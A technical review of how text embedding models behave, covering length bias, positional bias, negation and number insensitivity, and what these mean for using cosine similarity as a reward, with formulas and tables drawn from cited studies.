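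The size of the encoder also affects the length of the documents it returns, but not always in the same direction. *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers* (2021) compares encoders of different sizes from the GTR family, all trained with cosine similarity. On six collections, larger encoders returned longer documents. On one of them, a collection of arguments called Touché, the largest encoder returned documents that were on average twice as long as those from the smallest. But on the COVID-19 collection, the largest encoder returned much shorter documents than the smaller ones.

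These results suggest that when embedding similarity is used as a reward, adding irrelevant text can raise the score of an output that has little in common with the reference and lower the score of one that closely matches it.

### Encoders with long context windows

No one appears to have published measurements of how baseline similarity changes with length for the long-window encoders of 2025 and 2026. Jina AI's experiment and the comparison by Zhou and colleagues used older models. Search tests on newer encoders provide some indirect evidence.

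Edy, Conti and Macé (2026), in *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics*, tested Qwen3-Embedding-4B on 649 queries and 56,718 passages from 13 collections. They estimated how much adding a passage of a given length worsened the ranking, and compared the result with what they would expect if length made no difference. They found no significant length bias.

jina-embeddings-v4 showed a strong bias toward longer passages when it kept a separate vector for every token. This method matches each query token with the most similar token in the passage and adds up the scores. The model processes text from left to right, so text added at the end does not change the earlier vectors. Each added token may therefore give a better match, but it can never lower the total. Qwen3-Embedding also processes text from left to right, but it produces one vector for the whole passage, so added text can lower the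 score.

The result for Qwen3 is encouraging but covers only a small part of the model's input range. The passages averaged 199 tokens, while *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) gives a context window of 32,000 tokens for all three model sizes. Edy and colleagues also measured ranking quality rather than cosine similarity, so an increase in baseline similarity could go unnoticed if it was small compared with the differences between relevant and irrelevant passages.

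Tests with longer documents show clearer problems. *PosIR* (2026) divides queries into four groups by the length of the relevant document, in steps of 512 tokens. Most encoders performed much worse on the longest documents, even though these fit in their context windows. For two of these encoders, the paper points to training on mostly short texts, for example up to 512 tokens.

A high score on a general benchmark may not mean that an encoder handles long documents well. For documents of up to 512 tokens, encoders' results in *PosIR* had a rank correlation of 0.73 with their results on MMTEB, a widely used collection of tests, but the correlation weakened as the documents got longer.

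With even longer documents, simple word matching can outperform embeddings. In *SAGE* (2026), the documents averaged 13,376 tokens and the encoders could process up to 32,000. BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, consistently beat encoders built from language models, including gte-Qwen2-7B.

*SAGE* contrasts this with BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark on which such encoders beat BM25. Its documents averaged 6,733 tokens, and the encoder processed only the first 4,096. But for 86.5% of the queries, the first 512 tokens of at least one relevant document contained the answer. The encoders' success on that benchmark therefore does not show that they can represent a whole long document well.

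In *Lost in a Single Vector*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) split each document into chunks, embedded the chunks separately and combined the results into a single vector. This raised the score of an encoder called Dream from 30.0 to 90.0 on a test that requires finding a short key in documents of more than 4,000 tokens. The chunked version still had to fit each document into one vector, so at least for Dream, much of the loss came from processing the whole document at once.

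## Why longer texts move closer together

An embedding works roughly like an average of everything a text contains. As a text gets longer, the features that differ between its parts partly cancel out, and the features that all texts share make up more of the embedding. All three published explanations of the length effect rely on this idea, but they differ on the cause. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* attributes the effect to the pooling step, and Zhou and colleagues attribute it to the attention layers. Gao and colleagues argue that the size of the effect depends on how much the meaning changes within a text.

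### Averaging token vectors

*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* models each token's final vector as a shared vector μ plus random noise. Averaging the vectors of a text's n tokens preserves μ but partly cancels the noise. If the noise in one token has an average squared length of N, the noise in the mean has an average squared length of N/n, so the text's vector has a squared length of about ‖μ‖² + N/n.

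A second text with unrelated content has independent noise, so on average only the shared parts contribute to the dot product, which is about ‖μ‖². Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors gives the expected cosine for texts of m and n tokens:

$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r/m}\,\sqrt{1+r/n}}, \qquad r = \frac{N}{\|\mu\|^2}$$

The ratio r compares the energy (squared length) of the noise in one token with the energy of the shared vector. For two texts of equal length, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + r/n). With r = 100, it gives these values:

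| Tokens | Cosine if both texts have this length | Cosine if the other text has 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 1,600 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The texts in this calculation share no content. The last column resembles an embedding reward with a fixed reference text. The cosine still rises with the length of the output, but it cannot exceed 0.71, because the noise in the reference does not shrink.

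A large r means weak anisotropy. The formula gives an average cosine of 1/(1 + r) between random single tokens, which is about 0.01 when r = 100 and 0.5 when r = 1. If r is 1, two unrelated texts of 25 tokens already score 0.96, so extra length can add very little. Length has the strongest effect when r is about equal to the number of tokens. The cosine is then about 0.5, and doubling both texts raises it to about 0.67.

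*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* reverses this relationship in its discussion. It says the length effect grows with anisotropy and uses r to measure anisotropy, but r falls as anisotropy grows. This error affects its explanation of results from CLIP, an OpenAI model that embeds images and captions in a shared space. Caption length explained 21% of the variation in cosine similarity with CLIP's usual pooling, which takes the vector of an end marker, but less than 1% with average pooling. The paper argues that contrastive training made CLIP less anisotropic, so r is small and averaging produces little length effect. By the paper's definition, however, weaker anisotropy would make r larger.

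The CLIP experiment is a poor test of the formula. The derivation assumes that both sides of a comparison come from the same distribution, but the experiment compared 400 captions with a single image of random noise.

The paper also tested the formula on random vectors, without a language model, and the cosines followed the prediction. This confirms the algebra, but the vectors did not match the case the paper describes. The derivation assumes a shared vector that far outweighs the noise, so r should be well below 1, but the random vectors had an r of about 41. At that value, two texts of 100 tokens should score 0.71, and a text of 100 tokens should score 0.79 against one of 333. With r = 0.5, both pairs would score above 0.99, and the difference would be too small to notice.

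Better evidence that pooling matters comes from centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of token vectors without first reducing each set to one vector. For programs under CodeLlama-7B, length and two other properties of the code together explained 72% of the variation in the cosine-based measure but only 13% of the variation in CKA, and the relationship with length changed direction. The results for translated sentences under Mistral-7B are weaker evidence. Length explained less than 1% of the variation in CKA there, but the CKA scores averaged 0.9997, so there was almost no variation to explain.

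### Attention as a low-pass filter

Zhou and colleagues study what happens before pooling. In signal processing, a low-pass filter removes rapid changes and keeps slow ones, just as blurring a photograph removes fine detail. In a text, the slowest component is the average of all the token vectors, and the rest is how each token's vector differs from that average.

Attention acts as a filter of this kind because it replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the vectors in the text. Suppose a text has two tokens with the values 10 and 0. In each round, the first token's new value is 0.7 times the first value plus 0.3 times the second, and the second token's is 0.4 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. After one round the values are 7 and 4, and after two they are 6.1 and 5.2, so the difference shrinks from 10 to 3 to 0.9. The filter theorem states that, in general, applying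 the same attention weights repeatedly makes the differences between tokens vanish relative to their average.

A second result links the filter to length. After a single attention step, the remaining differences are at most the previous differences multiplied by two factors. One measures how much a learned matrix can stretch the vectors, and the other, σ, depends on the attention weights. Zhou and colleagues derive an upper bound on σ by treating the attention scores as random. For long texts, this bound is roughly inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of tokens, so making a text 16 times as long cuts the bound by about half.

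A falling upper bound does not prove that σ itself falls, because σ may already have been below the new bound. Zhou and colleagues therefore also measured the filtering in trained models.

The theory also does not fully explain why different texts move closer together. It explains why the tokens within one text become more alike, but the tokens of a text about cats could all converge on one vector and those of a text about courts on a very different one. The two texts move closer together only if their averages are already similar, for instance because the encoder gives all its vectors a shared direction. Networks also add each token's previous vector back after the attention step, which preserves some of the differences between tokens.

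How much the filter matters probably depends on the pooling method. Average pooling would cancel the differences between tokens even if attention preserved them. An encoder that keeps only the first or last token relies on attention to gather the whole text into that token's vector. Gao and colleagues treat this as another weighted average, although they ignore several parts of the network to do so. In their analysis, the pooling method changes the weights but does not remove the averaging.

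### Changes of meaning within a text

The explanation from Gao and colleagues starts with sentences instead of tokens. They take a text of k sentences, scale each sentence's vector to length 1, and treat the text's embedding as the average of these vectors. If D is the mean distance (1 minus the cosine) over all pairs of sentences in the text, the earlier relation between the average cosine and the length of the average vector becomes

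$$\|\mu\|^2 = 1 - \frac{k-1}{k}D$$

Here μ is the average within a single text. Its length also equals the mean cosine between the average and the individual sentences. To see why, add up the dot products of all k sentences with μ. Because the sentences add up to kμ, the total is k‖μ‖². Dividing by k and by the length of μ leaves ‖μ‖. The mean distance from the sentences to the text's embedding is therefore

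$$1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{k-1}{k}D}$$

By Theorem 1, the more a text's sentences differ from one another, the further its embedding moves away from them. For ten sentences with a mean pairwise cosine of 0.75, the text's embedding has a mean cosine of 0.88 with the sentences. This falls to 0.57 if the mean pairwise cosine is 0.25.

Real encoders read a whole text at once instead of averaging separate sentence embeddings, so Gao and colleagues checked the theorem on joined text. They joined sentences in groups of ten. Some groups were consecutive sentences, some came from different places in the same document, and some came from anywhere in the corpus. In all 25 combinations of encoder and corpus, the more varied a group's sentences were, the further the joined text's embedding tended to be from the embeddings of those sentences, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.99.

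Theorem 2 concerns the distances between texts. Take a corpus of n sentence vectors with a mean pairwise cosine of S, and replace each vector by its average with k others chosen at random. The mean dot product between the new vectors rises by

$$(1-\alpha^2)\frac{1-S}{n}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{n-1-k}{(k+1)(n-1)}$$

The mean dot product always rises, and the rise grows with k. Gao and colleagues describe this result as an inevitable collapse. But the rise is divided by n, so it is small when the corpus is large. With 1,000 sentences, S = 0.25 and nine added sentences, it is about 0.0007. It occurs only because two mixtures from the same finite corpus sometimes contain the same sentence.

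The cosine rises much more because averaging shortens the vectors. In the same example, the squared length of each mixture falls from 1 to about 0.325. The dot product stays near 0.25, so the cosine becomes 0.25/0.325, or about 0.77. Gao and colleagues mention this shortening in a remark after the proof, although it accounts for almost all of the increase.

For mixtures of K random sentences from a large corpus, the expected cosine is

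$$\frac{KS}{1+(K-1)S}$$

This formula is equivalent to the one for averaging tokens, with sentences in place of tokens. Writing S as 1/(1 + r) turns it into 1/(1 + r/K). If S is 0, the cosine stays at 0 however many sentences each text contains, so averaging brings texts together only when they already have something in common. But even a small positive S can lead to a large increase. If S is 0.1, mixtures of ten sentences should score 0.53.

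Real texts are not random mixtures, because their sentences usually concern the same subject. Let B be the mean cosine between sentences from different texts and W the mean cosine between sentences of the same text. The same steps then give

$$\cos = \frac{KB}{1+(K-1)W}$$

With B = 0.25 and K = 10, the outcome depends heavily on W:

| Content of each text | W | Cosine between two texts |
|---|---|---|
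| One sentence ten times | 1 | 0.25 |
| Ten related sentences | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Ten random sentences | 0.25 | 0.77 |

As K grows, the cosine approaches B/W. For a text that stays on its subject, the cosine therefore levels off well below 1. This could explain why the average score from all-mpnet-base hardly changed when Liu and Shu lengthened Reddit comments from 10 to 150 words.

Gao and colleagues use "semantic shift" to measure how much the meaning changes within a text. They calculate it by adding up the distances between neighbouring sentences and multiplying the sum by the mean distance between all pairs of sentences. In their tests, kinds of text with more semantic shift also had more concentrated embeddings. They conclude that semantic shift, rather than length, is the main cause of severe concentration.

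Semantic shift is better understood as a combination of length and variety than as an alternative to length, because it grows as a text gets longer. If all distances between sentences are 0.5, a text of five sentences has a semantic shift of 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, and a text of ten sentences has 9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.25, even though the second text is no more varied per sentence.

### Experiments with repeated text

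Repeating a text adds tokens without adding meaning. Under the sentence formula, repetition should not change the cosine, since W is 1. Experiments with real encoders have had mixed results.

In *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) found that repeating two texts can greatly increase their cosine similarity. They trained MiniLM, a small BERT-type network, on pairs of duplicate questions from Quora. The questions averaged 13.9 tokens, and 98.5% had fewer than 30. The trained encoder gave "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" a cosine of 0.06. Repeating each question 100 times raised it to 0.42.

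Repeating the text of two related questions, one about natural language processing and the other about computational linguistics, raised their cosine similarity from 0.50 to 0.63. The gap between the related and the unrelated pair shrank from 0.44 to 0.21. Across a larger set of sentence pairs, the trained encoder also generally gave higher scores after repetition, while the untrained network gave lower scores.

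Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise to the marker at the front of the text, which they did not repeat. Suppose a token gives 20% of its attention to the marker, 40% to the most important word and 20% to each of two other words. With 100 copies of the words, the marker's share falls to about 0.2%, while the copies of the important word together receive about 50% and those of each other word about 25%. Contrastive training had already pulled the vectors of minor words towards those of the important ones, and the researchers argue that the extra attention strengthens this pull in every layer. In their measurements, repetition made a text's tokens more alike in the trained encoder and less alike in the untrained one.

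The proof shows that the important word gains more percentage points of attention than any other word. But every word's share grows by the same 25%, so the important word still receives twice as much attention as each of the others. The calculation therefore explains why the marker loses influence better than it explains why one word should become more dominant.

The argument also assumes that a token's position has little influence on its vector. To test this, Xiao and colleagues shuffled the words of ordinary sentences and found that contrastive training made encoders much less sensitive to word order. This does not show that the assumption holds for a text of several hundred tokens. The Quora questions almost never reached position 30, so training did little to help the encoder handle later positions well. Unfamiliar positions could have caused part of the rise.

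Gao and colleagues repeated sentences only two, five or ten times, and used general-purpose encoders. They compared these repeated texts with texts made from consecutive sentences and texts made from random ones. With bge-large and scientific abstracts, going from one sentence to ten random sentences reduced the mean distance between texts about three times as much as repeating one sentence ten times. The reduction for consecutive sentences was between the two. They report the same order for e5-large and all-mpnet, on both the abstracts and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

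The order matches what the sentence formula predicts, but repetition had a mild effect where the formula predicts none. Training length is the most likely reason the effect was larger in the encoder trained on Quora questions. Xiao and colleagues found that contrastive training spread embeddings evenly only over the range of lengths it had covered. Their encoder was trained on short questions, and they gave it texts many times longer. Ten copies of a sentence would usually stay within the range of a general-purpose encoder. If this is right, repetition changes the score little within the trained range and a lot far beyond it, while mixing meanings raises the score in both cases. A direct test would repeat the same texts 2 to 100 times and compare encoders that differ only in the length of their training texts.

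These experiments are evidence against the idea that the number of tokens alone brings texts together, but they do not refute the filter theory. If positions and the unrepeated marker have no effect, the copies of a word equally share the attention that the word received before. Every token then receives the same weighted average as in the original text, so the strength of the filter does not change. The bound on σ assumes random attention scores, and exact copies violate that assumption.

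Comparing consecutive sentences with random ones is more informative, because both kinds of text contain the same number of sentences. If only length mattered, their embeddings would be equally concentrated. The random mixtures were more concentrated, so the variety of the content matters too.

### How well averaging predicts real scores

Published measurements allow a rough check of the formula for random mixtures, which uses the average score of short texts to predict the score of texts that each join K of them. The table applies the formula to the measurements from Jina AI and from Liu and Shu. Its last column gives the number of equally weighted, unrelated pieces that would produce the measured score.

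| Texts and encoder | Pieces joined | Predicted | Measured | Equivalent unrelated pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences into abstracts, jina-embeddings-v3 | 4.3 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 1.5 |
| Abstracts into blocks, jina-embeddings-v3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 3.7 |
| Comments from 10 to 150 words, BGE-base | 15 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 1.9 |
| Comments from 10 to 150 words, DeBERTa-v3 | 15 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 3.2 |

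The formula predicts too high a score every time. This is expected for abstracts and comments, because their sentences are related. An average abstract has more than four sentences but behaves like a mixture of only one and a half unrelated sentences.

The blocks should fit better, since each joins ten separate abstracts. For S = 0.343 and K = 10, the formula gives 3.43/4.087, or 0.84, but the measured average was 0.66. One possible reason is that the encoder does not give all the abstracts equal weight. If their weights are w₁ to w₁₀ and add up to 1, the expected cosine becomes

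$$\frac{S}{S+(1-S)\sum w_i^2}$$

With equal weights, the sum of squares is 0.1 and the formula again gives 0.84. If the first abstract had about half the total weight and the others shared the rest equally, the sum would be about 0.27 and the formula would give the measured 0.66.

Some imbalance of this kind is plausible. Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) changed the order of the segments in long documents and found that current encoders over-represent early segments (*Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*). But they did not measure the weights in Jina AI's blocks, and the numbers fit equally well if abstracts in the same block resemble each other more than abstracts from different blocks. If the mean cosine between abstracts in the same block were 0.47 instead of 0.34, equal weights would also produce a score of 0.66.

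Averaging therefore predicts the direction of the length effect and the order of repeated, consecutive and random text. It can't predict the size of the effect from length alone, because the size also depends on how similar the parts of a text are and how much weight the encoder gives to each.

### Higher scores against everything, lower scores for the best match

Averaging raises a text's score against unrelated passages and lowers its score against the passages it contains. This is why long documents can look similar to unrelated text and still rank below short documents in a search. Suppose a text consists of K unrelated sentences and every pair of different sentences has a cosine similarity of 0.25. The table compares the text's embedding with those of one of its own sentences and a sentence from elsewhere.

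| Sentences in the text | Cosine with a sentence it contains | Cosine with an unrelated sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.03 |

Both scores approach 0.5, the square root of 0.25. When the text has 50 sentences, the cosine barely depends on whether the text contains the sentence it is compared with. The first column of scores comes from Theorem 1. The scores in the second column rise because the dot product with an unrelated sentence stays at 0.25 while the text's vector becomes shorter.

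Gao and colleagues used 1,000 sentences as search queries to measure the loss of specific matches. They first found each query's nearest neighbours among the single sentences of the corpus, where the best match is the query itself. They then replaced every sentence with a longer text that began with it, and counted how many of the same neighbours the search still returned.

When the longer texts only repeated their first sentence, the best match stayed the same in about 98% to 100% of cases. The top three or five results changed more, with an overlap that was often between 70% and 80%. Adding consecutive sentences instead changed the results much more. With bge-large and scientific abstracts, the best match stayed the same in 72% of cases for texts of two sentences and 42% for texts of ten, while the overlap among the top five fell from about 50% to 28%. With e5-large, that overlap fell from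 about 55% to 21%.

Random sentences reduced the overlap more than consecutive sentences did in most of the results, and Gao and colleagues conclude that random sentences do the most harm. The best match for bge-large was an exception. With ten random sentences per text, the search kept it in 57% of cases, compared with 42% for consecutive sentences.

The scoring method may explain this exception, and it also overstates the damage. Each text is a run of ten consecutive sentences, and the runs overlap, so up to ten texts can contain the same query. Only the text that starts with the query counts as correct, although a person searching for that sentence might be satisfied with any of them. The other texts also contain sentences near the query, which are often about the same subject and may match it well. A random mixture that includes the query surrounds it with unrelated material, so it competes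 less strongly.

Both changes are smaller when a text stays on one subject. If the ten sentences of a text have a mean cosine of 0.5 with each other instead of 0.25, the text scores 0.74 against one of its own sentences and 0.34 against an unrelated one. The difference is 0.40, about three times as large as for ten unrelated sentences.

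## What a single vector leaves out

Some parts of a text have little or no effect on its embedding. An encoder with a short context window never processes the end of a long text, and even encoders that process the whole text tend to give the opening more weight. Adding "not" to a sentence or changing a number in it may hardly move the vector.

### Text beyond the context window

E5-large embeds only the first 512 tokens of a text (roughly 400 English words) and drops the rest, whether the text is the reference or the output. If the reference were 2,048 tokens long, only its first quarter would affect the reward.

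In 2024, when Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongEmbed*, introduced a collection of tests for long documents, encoders typically read 512 tokens. Newer ones often read far more. The table gives the windows of encoders in the tests below:

| Context window (tokens) | Encoders |
|---|---|
| 512 | E5-large, E5-RoPE-base, Cohere Embed English v3.0, first Granite English models |
| 1,024 | Mosaic-BERT |
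| 8,192 | BGE-M3, Nomic-Embed-Text v1.5, jina-embeddings v2 and v3, mGTE, Granite R2 |
| 32,768 | Qwen3-VL and GME-Qwen2-VL, which embed both text and images |

When a text is too long for an encoder, the software determines which part is cut. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, cut texts from the end, while Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MMLongEmbed*, removed the middle. Software can do either without warning, so anyone using an encoder as a reward should count the tokens first.

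*Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025) uses the LongEmbed tests to compare two encoders that read 512 tokens with two successors that read 8,192. When the task was to find the document containing a short key, the older pair succeeded 39% of the time and the newer pair 83% and 69%. The two generations also differ in other ways, so the longer window may not account for the whole gain. On another task, where a fact is hidden in a long text, the newer encoders reached only 50% and 55%.

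### The extra weight of the opening

Lee and colleagues measured how far an embedding moves when the beginning, middle or end of a text changes. They took 200 texts from each of five collections: medical abstracts, essays by Paul Graham, Amazon reviews, formal arguments and Reddit posts. They inserted Lorem ipsum, meaningless filler, into each text and compared the new embedding with the original. The filler lowered the cosine similarity by up to 12.3% more at the start than at the end, and by up to 8.5% more at the start than in the middle.

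Their encoders represent token positions in different ways. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the original text and the same text after an insertion equal to 20% of its length.

| How the encoder registers position | Encoders | Filler at the start | Filler at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a vector for each position | BGE-M3, E5-large | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotates token vectors by an angle that depends on position | Nomic-Embed-Text, E5-RoPE-base | 0.819 | 0.968 |
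| Reduces attention between distant tokens | jina-embeddings-v2, Mosaic-BERT | 0.981 | 0.999 |

In cosine distance (1 minus the cosine), filler at the start had about three times the effect of filler at the end in the first row and nearly six times in the second. The encoders in the last row look the most robust, but this may be misleading for Mosaic-BERT. It is a general BERT-type network, and networks without similarity training often give all pairs of texts scores close to 1, which would hide a large change.

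Deleting text had a similar effect. When Lee and colleagues removed half of the sentences from the start, the median cosine was 10.6% lower than when they removed half from the end. When they removed half from the middle, the median cosine was 0.95.

Truncation probably exaggerates these differences. Some of the essays run to tens of thousands of words, and three of the seven encoders tested process only 512 tokens. If a text already fills that window, filler added at the end is cut off and has no effect, while filler added at the start pushes real content out.

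Lee and colleagues also estimated how much each sentence contributes to a document's embedding. They embedded every sentence separately and used linear regression to find the weighted sum of these vectors closest to the document's embedding. If a two-sentence text gets weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the first sentence counts a third more than the second. The weighted sums explained 87.6% of the variation in the document embeddings on average, which supports the idea that an embedding is roughly like an average of a text's parts. The weights fell from the beginning of a text to its end.

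Writers often put the main point first, so the opening may deserve more weight. To control for this, Lee and colleagues shuffled the sentences and repeated the regression. Earlier positions still received more weight, but the correlation between position and weight was only -0.08 to -0.13, depending on how the encoder represents position. The correlation was strongest in texts of 5 to 15 sentences, at -0.12 to -0.20, and indistinguishable from zero in texts of more than 45 sentences. The bias in the shuffled texts is therefore real, but much weaker than the headline figure of 12.3% suggests.

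### Newer encoders

*Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) finds the same tendency in six stronger encoders. It compares the embeddings of whole web texts, which average 339 words, with the embeddings of their beginnings, middles and ends. A separate search test uses passages of 500 to 1,023 words and questions that each concern a particular third of a passage. The search test is scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores when the right passage ranks nearer the top.

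| Encoder | Cosine of the whole with its beginning, middle, end | Search score by place of the answer: beginning, middle, end |
|---|---|---|
| bge-m3 | 0.92, 0.81, 0.78 | 88.6, 84.8, 80.4 |
| stella_en_400M_v5 | 0.93, 0.85, 0.83 | 88.2, 83.9, 79.0 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.90, 0.74, 0.78 | 86.1, 83.8, 82.1 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 0.87, 0.78, 0.78 | 87.5, 84.9, 81.8 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.93, 0.88, 0.87 | 92.7, 90.6, 88.0 |
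| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.84, 0.74, 0.77 | 87.4, 88.4, 88.1 |

The paper describes voyage-3-large and NV-Embed-v2 as largely robust. For voyage-3-large, this is true mainly on a second collection of much shorter passages. On the longer passages, its score was 4.7 points lower when the answer was at the end than when it was at the beginning, a slightly larger drop than text-embedding-3-large had. NV-Embed-v2 found late answers as easily as early ones, but its embedding of a whole text was still closest to the beginning. An embedding reward uses the cosine similarity itself, so a model that does well at search may still weight parts of an output unequally.

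Pooling explains only part of the bias. When bge-m3 kept a separate vector for every token, its search score still fell from 92.1 to 86.7. Rerankers, which read the question and passage together and score them directly, showed almost no decline.

These web texts kept their natural order, so their openings may have been more representative of the whole text. Schuhmacher and colleagues ruled out this explanation by joining three to six Wikipedia articles into one document and rearranging them so that each article appeared in every position. The table gives the average cosine similarity between a three-article document and each of its articles on its own.

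| Encoder and language | First article | Second article | Third article |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGTE, English | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| mGTE, German | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| jina-embeddings-v3, English | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| jina-embeddings-v3, German | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

For German text, mGTE embeds a document almost as if it contained only its first article. Italian, Korean and Hindi gave similar results, while Chinese was closer to English under mGTE. Testing only in English would therefore have missed most of the problem with this encoder.

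The two encoders pool differently. mGTE keeps only the vector of the marker at the front, and in the later layers this marker attended more to the first 128 tokens of text than to any later 128-token stretch. This attention pattern only partly matched the bias. jina-embeddings-v3 averages over all tokens, so pooling gives each token equal weight. But when Schuhmacher and colleagues averaged only the tokens of one article within the document, the result resembled the embedding of that article alone less if the article came later. The layers before pooling had already changed the later tokens more.

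The cause of this positional bias is less clear. Lee and colleagues point to truncation in training. If developers cut off the ends of long texts, the network trains on early positions more often than late ones. An earlier study by Coelho and colleagues, as summarized in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025), instead attributes the bias to contrastive training and writers' habit of putting important information first. An encoder could learn from ordinary documents to give early text more weight and still do so on shuffled ones, so shuffling the test texts can't show which explanation is right.

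If the truncation account is right, articles should be represented steadily worse towards the end of a document. jina-embeddings-v3 mostly fits this prediction, but mGTE does not. In German documents of six articles, mGTE represented the second article worst, 0.22 below the first, while the fifth was only 0.05 below the first.

### Finding a fact deep in a document

An encoder with a context window of 32,000 tokens accepts a text of that length, but a single fact in the text may not affect the embedding. Researchers test whether it does by hiding a "needle", a sentence with the answer to a query, at different depths in a long document.

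In *Long-Context Embedding Models are Blind Beyond 4K Tokens*, Ognawala and C-G (March 2025) reported results close to chance in documents of more than 4,000 tokens, even when the query and the needle shared the same words.

Wang and colleagues ran a harder version in 2026 with 11 encoders that accept at least 32,000 tokens. Their documents mixed text and images and ranged from 256 to 32,768 tokens. For each length and depth, an encoder had to pick the right document from 25 with similar needles. One needle was "The first band to play on the Moon was the Virtual Rocket Band", and a competing document had the same sentence with Venus in place of the Moon.

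Most encoders found the needle reliably only in documents of up to about 2,000 tokens. In longer documents, they did worst when the needle was in the middle. Averaged over all document lengths and needle positions, they ranked the right document first for 35% to 56% of the text needles, compared with 4% for guessing. Larger models showed nearly the same pattern as smaller ones from the same family.

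All 11 encoders handle images as well as text, so text-only encoders may do better. The test is also stricter than most searches because its needles are similar. That strictness is appropriate for a reward, since outputs for the same prompt also tend to resemble one another, and a right one may differ from a wrong one by a single sentence.

### Negation

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a sentence from a text about university grants. One includes "additional funding may be available in Fiscal Year 2001" and continues for about 30 more words. The other is the same but has "may very well" instead of "may". The cosine similarities come from SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder.

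| Sentences compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| "may be available" and "may very well be available" | 0.96 |
| The same pair after negating one of the sentences | 0.98 |

The contradiction scores higher than the near-paraphrase. One pair can't show how often this happens, but other examples show a similar problem. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) includes a headline about a polar bear study that may help fight obesity. People rated a paraphrase of it 0.96 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, but most of the general-purpose encoders in the comparison didn't score the paraphrase much higher than a negated version of the headline.

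*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) comes closest to testing embeddings as a reward would use them. It uses GTE-large-en-v1.5 to compare a reference answer with a language model's conclusion and with the reference's negation. The reference and its negation had the second-highest similarity of all the pairs compared, behind only the reference and the model's conclusion. An output that asserted the opposite of the right answer would therefore have earned a high reward.

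The word "not" does leave a trace in the vector. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studies encoders that place captions and images in a shared space. It subtracts the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many concepts. The differences point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62 between them, and their length is 31% of an embedding's length. For two vectors of length 1 whose difference has length δ, the cosine is

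$$1-\frac{\delta^2}{2}$$

With δ = 0.31, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.95. A noticeable and fairly consistent shift therefore lowers the cosine by only 0.05, because the formula squares the shift. These results suggest that the information is partly present but that the cosine reflects it poorly, although they come from captions and may not apply to text-only encoders.

### Numbers

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the answers were "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" and "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake". An encoder passed if the right answer had the higher cosine similarity with the question.

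Accuracy averaged 54% over 18 ways of writing the numbers, where guessing gives 50%. Encoders built from large language models averaged 56%, and smaller BERT-type ones 51%. Accuracy was 62% for decimals such as 0.8 but only 50% for four-digit whole numbers. The best single result, 74% by NV-Embed-v2, was also for such decimals.

Deng and colleagues suggest that training focuses on the overall meaning of a sentence or paragraph and neglects such details. This is plausible under a contrastive loss, because most of the non-matching texts in a training batch belong to other queries and usually concern other subjects, so an encoder can separate them from the matching text without using the numbers.

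The test is harder than the comparison in most embedding rewards, because the encoder has to detect that 20 is more than 15. If the reference text contains "20%", an output with "20%" would probably score higher than an otherwise identical one with "5%". But the difference in score could easily be smaller than the effect of rewording the rest of the sentence.

### Roles and order

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, so an encoder can tell them apart only by how attention mixes information between tokens. Xiao and colleagues found that contrastive training makes encoders much less sensitive to word order. Recent controlled tests of how text encoders handle swapped roles or reordered sentences are hard to find, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

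The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested how well encoders match a summary with a video. On one collection, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 93% of the time when the other candidates were different videos, but 21% of the time when they were the same video with its events reordered. Judging by the numbers of queries and candidates, each video had about four versions, so an encoder that recognized the video but ignored the order would score around 25%.

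Encoders detected replaced text more often. For government reports, the competing versions had a quarter or half of their text replaced with passages from similar reports. Qwen3-VL-8B ranked the original first 66% of the time, down from 81% when the other candidates were unmodified reports. In the remaining third of cases, it gave the highest score to a report with a large irrelevant section or to a different report altogether.

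### One false claim in a true paragraph

Averaging makes a small error even harder to detect in a longer text. Suppose a paragraph has K sentences with vectors of length 1 and a mean cosine of W with each other. Someone changes one sentence, and the new version has a cosine of c with the old one and the same similarity to the rest. If the encoder averages the sentences, the cosine between the two paragraphs falls short of 1 by

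$$\frac{1-c}{K+K(K-1)W}$$

For ten sentences with W = 0.5, the denominator is 55. If a negated sentence has a cosine of 0.98 with the original, the paragraph with the false claim scores 0.9996 against the true one. Replacing the sentence with any other sentence on the same subject (c = 0.5) would still give a score of 0.991.

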